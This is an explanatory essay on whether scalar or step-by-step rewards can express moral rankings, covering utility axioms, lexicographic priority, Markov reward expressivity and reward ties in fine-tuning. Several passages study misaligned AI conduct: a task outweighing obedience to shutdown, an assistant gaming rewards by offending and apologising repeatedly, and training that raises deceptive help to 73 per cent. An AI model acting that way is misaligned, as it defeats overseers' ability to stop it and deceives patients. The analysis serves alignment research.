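The formula −d + h/(1 + h) puts honesty first when outcomes are certain, but not when they are uncertain. A plan that gives 1 unit of help and has a 1 per cent chance of involving a lie has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.49, while honest inaction has a value of 0. The formula therefore ranks the risky plan higher, so it is wrong if the designer wants honesty to come first under risk too.

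Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a single function can reproduce a ranking of lotteries if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies two other axioms, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, then tossing a coin, however biased, between p and any third lottery r is at least as good as tossing the same coin between q and r. Continuity requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

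Continuity lets us assign a number to each outcome. The worst outcome, S, gets 0 and the best, M, gets 1. Any outcome in between gets the probability of M at which a lottery between M and S is exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. Under v, N gets 0.6, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0, which is the value v gives N. L gets 0.4 by the same method. Independence then ensures that comparing probability-weighted averages of these numbers ranks more complicated lotteries correctly.

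The best-known violations of independence come from an example by the economist Maurice Allais. People are offered a choice in a lottery with 100 tickets. They can have $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. Many people take the certain $2,400. When both options are changed so that those 66 tickets pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the 66 tickets still pay the same under either option.

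A moral concern for fairness can also conflict with independence. Suppose that two patients equally need a single dose, and it is equally good for either to get it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is exactly as good as handing it to one of them. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer will disagree. The designer can restore independence by recording in the state whether the patients had an equal chance. Decision theorists treat Allais's example the same way, by including in the outcome the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one can make any preferences satisfy the axioms, which then rule nothing out. This matters less for a reward designer, whose aim is to find a function that fits the ranking, even if that takes a longer description of the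 state.

### Without continuity, a list of numbers

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking satisfies all the axioms except continuity, expected utility survives, but each outcome has a vector of utilities instead of a single one. To compare two lotteries, one averages the vectors entry by entry and then compares the averages lexicographically. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that any complete, transitive and independent ranking that a scalar can't represent must therefore have a lexicographic representation.

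The theorem is stated for vectors with finitely many entries. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove a more general version that allows infinitely many. The vector needs one entry for each class of moral differences, and two differences belong to the same class if neither is infinitely larger than the other. One difference is infinitely larger than another if even a tiny chance of making the first outweighs a near-certainty of making the second. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* had already explained the hierarchy similarly, using classes of preference intervals.

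A designer can rescale any entry by a positive factor, add a constant to it, or add a multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower one without changing the ranking. The last change is safe because the lower entry matters only when the higher ones tie. Adding a lower-priority entry to a higher one can change the ranking. For example, adding help to the honesty entry would let enough help outweigh a lie.

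Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a particular moral view needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition, the Safety First axiom, under which it needs two. The axiom treats one outcome, X, as infinitely bad. In the care assistant's case, X could be giving the patient a fatal overdose. Safety First holds if any lottery with some chance of X, however small, is worse than every lottery with no chance of X.

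A plan that brings about X with probability ε, and M otherwise, shows how this breaks continuity. M is better than N, and N is better than X, so continuity requires some ε at which the plan is exactly as good as N for certain. But the plan is better than N at ε = 0 and worse at every ε above 0, so they never tie. A scalar reward can't produce this ranking. If X gets −1,000,000 and M and N keep their values of 2 and 0, the plan has a higher expected reward than N whenever ε is below about two in a million. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it.

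Safety First also settles comparisons between two risky plans. Suppose plan P is safe with probability 0.8 and plan Q with probability 0.6. Both have at least a 20 per cent chance of X, and by independence we can ignore that shared part. The remaining choice is between a safe lottery and one with a 25 per cent chance of X, so P is better. If the two plans are equally safe, the comparison depends on their outcomes when X doesn't happen.

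Shakerinava and colleagues assume that continuity holds among the safe lotteries and that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. They prove that a ranking fits these assumptions exactly when it has a two-entry utility that assigns (0, u′(o)) to each safe outcome o, where u′ is an ordinary scalar utility, and (−1, 0) to X. Averaging over a lottery makes the first entry minus the probability of X. For example, a plan with a 99 per cent chance of M and a 1 per cent chance of X gets (−0.01, 1.98). It ranks below a plan with a 99.5 per cent chance of N and a 0.5 per cent chance of X, which gets (−0.005, 0). *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a closely related theorem, in which continuity holds on one part of the options and every option outside it is incommensurably better or worse.

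The result extends to agents that collect rewards step by step, if past events never change the ranking of what may follow. The exceptions are events, such as X, that end everything of value, after which nothing makes a difference. At any other step, the total's first entry is the same as the future's. Its second entry is the future's discounted second entry plus the step's reward multiplied by the probability that the future stays safe. If a step earns 2, and the future has a 10 per cent chance of X and a second entry of 5 with no discounting, the total is (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 5) = (−0.1, 6.8). With d priorities, each step has a vector of d rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor.

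### Without completeness, a set of utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that people can always compare two alternatives. They thought that dropping this assumption would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but didn't work it out. Robert Aumann made the first serious attempt in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok completed the theory four decades later in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. In their representation, lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when every utility function in a set U gives p at least as high an expected value. They prove that such a set exists whenever a transitive ranking satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom, provided that the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of outcomes does.

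For example, with the earlier range of permissible deception weights, from 4 to 7, U contains h − wd for every w in that range. Comparing outcomes at the two extremes is enough, because every function in between is a weighted average of them. The values at weights 4 and 7 are (0, 0) for N, (2, 2) for M and (1, −2) for L. M is better than both N and L, which are incomparable with each other. A coin toss between M and L has the values (1.5, 0). It is better than N because it is higher at weight 4 and equal at weight 7, even though L, one of its possible results, is incomparable with N.

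Aumann looked for a single function that agrees with every definite verdict and assigns equal values to equally good options. The weight 5.5 gives such a function here, but it assigns N a value of 0 and L a value of −0.5, which ranks N above L even though the two are incomparable. Dubra and colleagues emphasise that the original ranking cannot be recovered from such a function. They also prove that one always exists under their axioms. Maximising it leads to an option that no other option beats. A scalar can therefore choose acceptably even when the morality is incomplete, but it loses the information that other choices would also have been acceptable.

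Utilities can represent even a ranking that isn't transitive, but the representation is more complex. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) represents any ranking that satisfies independence with a collection of sets of utilities, called coalitions. One lottery is at least as good as another if every coalition contains a utility whose expected value is at least as high for the first lottery. With three utilities and a coalition for each pair, this rule is majority voting, which can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

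Incompleteness also causes a problem for continuity. McCarthy and colleagues compare two versions of the axiom that are equivalent for complete rankings satisfying independence. Without completeness, the two versions together imply that if x is comparable with y, and y with z, then x is comparable with z. Here N is comparable with M, and M with L, but N is not comparable with L, so one version must fail. The version that fails says that an option better than N stays better after adding a small enough risk of something worse than N. The coin toss with values (1.5, 0) is better than N. Even a tiny risk of S, whose values are (−1, −4), brings the second value below 0, so the plan is no longer better than N. It isn't worse either, which makes this failure much milder than the one under Safety First, but it occurs with finite weights and no infinitely bad outcome.

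### A recent case for dropping both axioms

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues against both completeness and continuity. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one difference in utility to be infinitely larger than another, as in Hausner's vectors. The paper models a robot that learns a person's utilities from their choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may then stop it.

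Benavoli and colleagues' argument about completeness considers a person who has two utilities in mind but must pick a winner. The weight the person gives each utility varies a little between occasions, so the person sometimes reverses an earlier choice, and the robot treats the reversal as irrational. If the robot is also certain of the person's utilities, deferring to the person is never its best option in the model. Letting the person answer that the options are incomparable removes this problem, and deferring to a rational person is then never a dominated choice. People who provide preference data for language models usually have to choose one option, so Benavoli and colleagues call the procedure flawed from the start. Their result depends on their particular model of wavering, but their advice to let people answer that options are incomparable is consistent with the experiments on incomplete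 preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues' argument against continuity concerns a shutdown instruction. If preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, the total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. A valuable enough task can then outweigh obedience. They propose making the shutdown part depend on what the person has instructed and giving it lexical priority, so that no task can outweigh it. This solves the problem as they set it up, but it is less clear whether safety requires lexical priority, as their title claims. If no task is worth more than 100, a bonus of 101 for obeying has the same effect whenever the robot knows for certain whether it is obeying. Lexical priority makes a difference only if task values have no upper limit, or if the robot acts without knowing for certain whether it is obeying.

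### Whether a sane morality violates continuity

Apparent counterexamples to continuity are easy to find. McCarthy and colleagues mention a common one: it seems at least permissible to refuse every gamble between gaining a dollar and being tortured to death, however small the chance of torture. An absolute prohibition on killing innocent people also seems to conflict with continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

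The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who would refuse to stake their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Most of us also think it permissible to drive to a shop for milk, which puts pedestrians at a very small risk, even though morality may be stricter about risking other people's lives than our own.

Someone who believes in an infinite gap could answer that we rightly treat very small risks as zero, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. If a care assistant takes a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone on a million separate occasions, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. The rule would therefore count each decision as safe but the whole policy as unsafe.

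Without a cut-off, Safety First has the opposite problem. Nearly everything a care assistant does affects the patient's chance of dying, so two options will almost never carry exactly the same risk. The assistant would have to give up any amount of help to reduce that risk by one part in a trillion, and the second entry would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach only suits objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

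Lexical priority is much more workable for a prohibition on the agent's own conduct, such as "do not lie", than for a rule such as "let nobody die". An assistant can usually find many options in which it tells no lie and obeys the shutdown instruction, and its chance of breaking the rule is exactly zero in all of them. These options tie on the first entry, so the assistant can choose among them by how much they help. A sane morality could well violate continuity by giving lexical priority to such prohibitions, but it is hard to see how it could do so by giving it to preventing deaths.

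No amount of evidence about people's choices could prove that a gap is infinite, and Hara and colleagues call continuity empirically untestable. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk might still accept one in a trillion. A designer can instead ask how large a risk of X would be acceptable in exchange for modest help. If the answer is one in a million, X should get a value of about −2 million on the scale of v, and a single number is enough. If no risk is acceptable, the designer should ask whether the assistant may leave the patient's bedside to fetch a glass of water, since even that carries some risk of X.

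## Testing whether a step-by-step reward can ask for the intended behaviour

One number for each finished outcome is enough to rank the outcomes, but reinforcement learning usually rewards the agent at every step. The discounted total of those rewards has to rank whole courses of behaviour. For some rankings that are easy to express with one number per outcome, no step-by-step reward produces totals in the same order.

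Suppose that on Monday the care assistant can either promise to read to the patient on Friday or make no promise. On Friday it has time to read or to clean the kitchen, but not both. It should read if it promised to, but otherwise cleaning is slightly more useful. A designer might value the four possible weeks like this:

| Monday | Friday | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Read | 3 |
| No promise | Clean | 2 |
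| No promise | Read | 1 |
| Promise | Clean | −3 |

These numbers work well as scores for finished weeks. But suppose Friday's state describes the patient and the kitchen and leaves out the promise. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state. Let Monday's reward be p for promising and q for not promising, and Friday's be x for reading and y for cleaning. The two better weeks have returns of p + γx and q + γy, and the two worse weeks have p + γy and q + γx. Both pairs add up to p + q + γ(x + y), so the better weeks cannot both score higher than the worse ones. If reading has the higher reward, the assistant will read even when it has promised nothing, and if cleaning does, it will break its promise.

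Rewarding each step also lets an agent collect the same reward repeatedly. If the assistant is rewarded for each apology and not penalised for the offence, it can increase its total reward by offending and apologising over and over. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who values each improvement on the previous day's time but doesn't mind slowing down, and so does best by alternating between slower and faster days. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ gives every state a number, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. Under such a scheme, the penalty for an offence roughly equals the later reward for the apology.

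A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences between policies to its meaning. We can therefore test a step-by-step reward by checking whether ranking policies by total reward gives the same order the designer would choose.

### Whether reward is enough

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004 as a way to organise thinking about goals. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the larger claim that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward, by which they mean a single number. Vamplew and colleagues wrote their paper in reply.

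The two sides disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues accept that a task can have several objectives, but hold that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them, along with different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They add that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also work for scalars, but not the reverse. That is true, but it doesn't show that any particular goal needs more than one entry. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The remark makes more sense given that an agent has to act, and so must settle its trade-offs somehow.

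Vamplew and colleagues also object that weighted sums can miss the best compromise. Suppose that three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for help and honesty. If the weights add up to 1, one of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced policy always scores 4, so no weights select it. A non-linear formula could select it, but such formulas are awkward to split into step-by-step rewards. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that should maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The second objective's running total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can calculate the true score until the end. Something outside the agent has to keep the totals, and the agent receives zero reward at every step but the last, so it learns little about which steps were good.

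The disagreement is narrower on particular abilities. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubt that it could account for generalising to new tasks or for the full complexity of human language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. An agent that has only seen a combined reward must learn again when the weights on the objectives change, but one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once.

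They also point out that evolution selects only for reproduction, yet produces animals with separate drives, and that food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a scalar reward can also vary with hunger if hunger is part of the state, which weakens the second example as evidence against scalars. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent maximising one reward could develop the ability to handle several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this in theory but think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical.

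Silver and colleagues illustrate their claim with an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a company. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. Even if Silver and colleagues are right that such a simple reward could produce great ability, that would not show that the reward specifies the intended behaviour. The pebble reward, for example, does not distinguish persuading helpers from deceiving them.

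### The axioms behind a step-by-step reward

Bowling and colleagues state the reward hypothesis in a form that can be proved. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length beyond some point. They also let the discount factor vary from step to step. A Markov reward can then represent the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

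| Axiom | What it rules out | A moral view in conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Options that nobody can rank | Justice and mercy are incomparable |
| Transitivity | Cycles | Z is better than A+, A+ than A, and A than Z |
| Independence | Preferences that depend on what else might have happened | Tossing a coin for a single dose is fairer than just handing it to someone |
| Continuity | Infinite priority | No benefit justifies any risk of a fatal overdose |
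| Temporal γ-indifference | Rankings of futures that depend on the past | A promise changes what one should do later |

Independence also rules out some constraints. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, an assistant should help as much as possible while keeping its expected honesty score at zero or above. Plan B gives 1 unit of help with an honesty score of −1, which breaks the constraint. Plan A has a 50% chance of the same result and a 50% chance of giving no help with an honesty score of +1. On average it gives 0.5 units of help with an honesty score of 0, so A is better than B. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third plan, which gives no help and has an honesty score of +1, the mixture with A gives 0.25 units of help and the mixture with B gives 0.5. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one with B is better, and this reversal violates independence. This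 may be a reason to doubt the constraint rather than the axiom, since it is odd for a lie to become acceptable because the agent was likely enough to be honest instead.

Many training methods add a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. Whether this bonus violates the independence axiom depends on which kinds of randomness the axiom covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

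The fifth axiom makes it possible to divide the ranking into steps. If u(h) is the value of a history h, then putting a step t in front of it must give a value of

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Putting the same step before two futures adds a fixed reward to each and multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor. Bowling and colleagues state this condition by comparing lotteries rather than assigning numbers to value. Without discounting, an agent with an even chance of each of two histories must not care which one gets the extra step at the beginning.

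The promise example fails this test. Reading is better than cleaning by 6 after a promise and worse by 1 without one. For the example to pass, both differences would have to equal the same number multiplied by a discount factor. Discount factors are never negative, so the differences could not have opposite signs.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that if γ(t) may take any non-negative value, the fifth axiom amounts to memorylessness, the condition that the past never changes which future is better. Promises, debts of gratitude, apologies and taking turns all violate this condition unless the state records the relevant facts. A designer can look for such violations by imagining two pasts that lead to the same state and asking whether the agent should ever behave differently after one than after the other.

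### A test for sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the task instead of the axioms and consider three ways to specify it: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories can express instructions such as reaching a goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reaching a halfway point within twenty. For each kind of specification, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

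Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. The promise example has the same structure. The acceptable policies are to promise and then read, or not to promise and then clean. If both policies were optimal, then reading and cleaning would both be optimal on Friday, and the assistant could promise on Monday and clean on Friday without losing any reward.

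Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Take the acceptable policies and their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. For each policy, calculate the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state.
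2. Multiply these counts by the unknown rewards and add up the results. This gives each policy's value as a linear formula.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value V, and every neighbour to have a value of at most V − ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, the rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

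In the promise example with γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies must have equal value, so p + 0.9x = V and q + 0.9y = V. Their neighbours must be worse by at least ε, so p + 0.9y ≤ V − ε and q + 0.9x ≤ V − ε. Adding the two inequalities gives p + q + 0.9(x + y) ≤ 2V − 2ε. But adding the two equations shows that the left side equals 2V, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm finds no reward. If Friday's state records whether the assistant made a promise, a reward of 1 for reading after a promise or cleaning without one, and 0 otherwise, works.

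Checking the neighbours is enough because one can make any policy optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Single changes must therefore link all the acceptable policies without passing through an unacceptable one. Designers can often check this by hand. For example, "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies on a grid, and each differs from the others in every square, so no Markov reward expresses it.

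The requirement that all acceptable policies be equally good is sometimes too strict. Suppose an assistant must check on a patient every day in the morning, the evening, or both. No Markov reward can make all three policies equally good and better than never checking. A reward of 1 for each check makes all three better than never checking, but it also makes two checks better than one, so the optimiser will always check twice. Abel and colleagues accept such a reward as a looser way of expressing the task.

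Another of their examples concerns a state that the agent never reaches. A designer might want an assistant that would refuse to forge a signature, even if nobody ever asks it to. If nobody asks, two assistants that differ only in how they would respond have the same return, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good. Someone who cares about character will reject that assumption, and a designer who suspects that somebody will ask once the assistant is in use may reject it too.

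Abel and colleagues tested many settings and found tasks that no Markov reward could express in nearly all of them. For each setting, usually one with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies. The share of tasks that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also tried their algorithm in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A standard learning method quickly found one of these policies using the algorithm's reward, whereas a conventional reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

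### Fairness, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter requirement. The reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and may stop at any of the others. If only the best policy mattered, a designer could easily specify a reward for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, by giving 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. But the designer would already need to know the right behaviour.

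They show that a Markov reward can replace several objectives only if some weighted sum of those objectives ranks policies in the intended order. Suppose that the assistant has ten hours to divide between two patients, and should maximise the care that the worse-off patient gets. The best plan is an even split, which gives each patient 5 hours, while giving all the hours to one patient leaves the other with 0. In a weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w, giving all the hours to the first patient scores 10w, giving them all to the second scores 10(1 − w), and the even split scores 5. All three plans tie if w is 0.5, and at any other weight the highest-scoring plan gives all the hours to one patient.

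Skalse and Abate show that the same problem affects lexicographic priority, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another. The exceptions are cases where only one objective makes any difference. The result isn't a problem for a utilitarian who already wants a weighted sum. It also assumes that the definition of a state is fixed, so it doesn't rule out a reward that uses a record of each patient's hours added to the state.

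Caution raises a similar difficulty. A treatment plan that reliably gives 5 units of benefit may be better than one with an even chance of 11 units or nothing, although the second has a higher average. Taking the square root of the benefit reverses the order, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. This is easy for a single decision, but over many steps the designer needs the square root of the total benefit. Five units add about 2.24 for a patient who has had none, but only about 0.53 for one who has already had 20. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases unless the state records the total.

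Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards order all conceivable trajectories the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. No Markov reward can therefore produce the square root, the logarithm or any other curved version of an existing return. The proof includes trajectories that are impossible in the actual environment. If every state has only one possible past, as in a branching tree, the designer can produce any of these curved versions with a Markov reward, but that reward may not work in a different environment.

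They also introduce modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A moral example would be that the patient must always be able to call another person for help, whether or not they ever do. For any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. But if the modal part makes a real difference, no single reward does so in every environment. If the telephone is in the hall, a designer could penalise the assistant for closing the bedroom door, but that penalty would be pointless in a home with a telephone by the bed.

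Skalse and Abate argue that listing the right states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. This objection is weaker if the designer has a reliable simulation that can work out the list automatically.

### Combining objectives that discount differently

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

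| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose that each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the combined ranking is indifferent whenever every objective is. Then, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. Suppose also that plans for tomorrow are ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. Delaying everything by one step multiplies each objective by its own discount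 factor, but must multiply the combined value by a single factor. Both can hold for all plans only if the discount factors are equal. If they are, the theorem supports the ordinary weighted sum.

If the discount factors differ, the solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing for one more day is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward now depends on the past, but the agent only has to store one extra number for each objective.

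This consistency has a moral drawback, because the preferences of the first day govern all later days. That may be reasonable for one person's plans, but not when an AI system serves several generations. Pitis therefore also proposes letting the influence of the original weights fade over time, which gives up some consistency so that later preferences count.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

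Many of these impossibility results disappear if the reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then enough. The reward for a step t after a history h is the change it makes in the value of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If both of Monday's options earn 0, then on Friday reading earns 3 after a promise and 1 without one, while cleaning earns −3 after a promise and 2 without one. Without discounting, the rewards always add up to the value of the finished week, because the values in between cancel out.

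The same method works for the two patients if an hour of care earns 1 when it raises the lower of their two totals and 0 otherwise. An even split of the ten hours then earns 5, and giving every hour to one patient earns 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gets all ten hours also earns 0, so this reward favours a fair result and not just a fair chance. In Skalse and Abate's version of the objective, the coin toss is as good as an even split because it gives each patient five hours on average.

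Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot represent rankings that violate the first four axioms. It also cannot represent some modal tasks, because a record of what happened does not show what else was possible. The number of histories is also a practical problem. If each step has ten possible combinations of observation and action, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, far too many for an agent to learn about separately. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

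In practice, a short record is often enough, such as whether the assistant made a promise or how many hours each patient has had. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for how an agent ranks its remaining plans when the ranking depends on a record updated at each step. One axiom applies to two plans that start in the same way. If the first plan's continuation is at least as good as the second's in every possible next state, given the updated record, then the first plan must be at least as good now.

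Designers can also specify the task without a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify tasks. Reward machines switch between reward functions as events occur, so they can give different rewards after a promise. Linear temporal logic expresses conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Each of these two can express tasks that the other cannot. Some of the 17 can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

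## Working out what an optimiser loses when two states share a reward

Suppose the designer finds no better reward and trains the care assistant on r = h − 3d. M (modest honest help) then ties with L (larger help by deceiving) at 2, and N ties with S at 0. We can use information theory to measure what the reward leaves out.

### Counting the lost bits

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before learning it. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, where p is each value's probability, and its unit is the bit. If the four outcomes are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The reward has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The loss is the uncertainty about the moral state that remains once the reward is known:

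H(state | reward) = H(state) − H(reward) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

The subtraction works because the state determines the reward. Learning the state gives the same information as learning the reward and then whatever the reward doesn't reveal about the state, so the two parts add up to H(state). In this example, the missing bit is whether the assistant deceived the patient.

No later processing of the reward can recover that answer, because the reward is 2 for both M and L. Adding random noise doesn't help, and neither does training a second model only on the logged rewards. The bit has to come from something else that still depends on the outcome, such as a transcript of what the assistant told the patient.

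This measure does not capture how morally bad the loss is, which has to be calculated separately. If only 1 per cent of the outcomes at each reward involve deception, the loss falls to about 0.08 bits, although each lie is as bad as before. Morally irrelevant details also add to the loss if the state includes them, so the designer should leave them out. Giving the four outcomes rewards of 1 to 4 loses no information, even if the optimiser then picks the worst one.

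### The starting policy breaks the tie

An optimiser has no ground for choosing between M and L, but a trained model will still produce one more often than the other. The usual way of fine-tuning language models shows where that difference comes from. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) under the new policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises this objective:

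π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula, and both works interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Dividing the formula for L by the formula for M gives

π*(L)/π*(M) = π₀(L)/π₀(M) × exp((r(L) − r(M))/β).

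Since the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and training doesn't change the ratio. If the model was four times as likely to produce L as M before training, it still is afterwards. The table shows this for β = 1, along with the result of training on the moral value v = h − 6d instead.

| Outcome | Before training | After training on r | After training on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: honest, no help | 40% | 10% | 31% |
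| M: honest, modest help | 10% | 18% | 57% |
| L: large help by deceiving | 40% | 70% | 11% |
| S: smaller help by deceiving | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

Training on r raises the total share of deceptive outcomes from 50 to 73 per cent, because L is common at the start and earns a high reward. A weaker penalty raises that share further. As β approaches zero, N and S disappear, and the model produces L 80 per cent of the time and M 20 per cent. A model that began four times as likely to help honestly (M) as to produce L would end up with the opposite split. Because L and M earn the same reward, the split between them depends on whatever shaped the starting policy, such as the text the model first learned from.

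Repeating the procedure doesn't change this. As a step in a longer argument, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that an update of this kind never changes the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward.

The formula describes the best policy under the penalised objective, which a real training run may not reach. Without the penalty, the ratio can even get worse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that climbs the gradient of expected reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, here its reward minus the current average, they show that

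d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

At the start of the example, the average reward is 1, so L and M both have an advantage of 1. The logarithm of the ratio of L's probability to M's then rises at a rate of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. L becomes still more likely relative to M, although their rewards are equal, because the optimiser reinforces the more common outcome more often. This drift slows as N and S become rare, since the advantages of L and M then approach zero.

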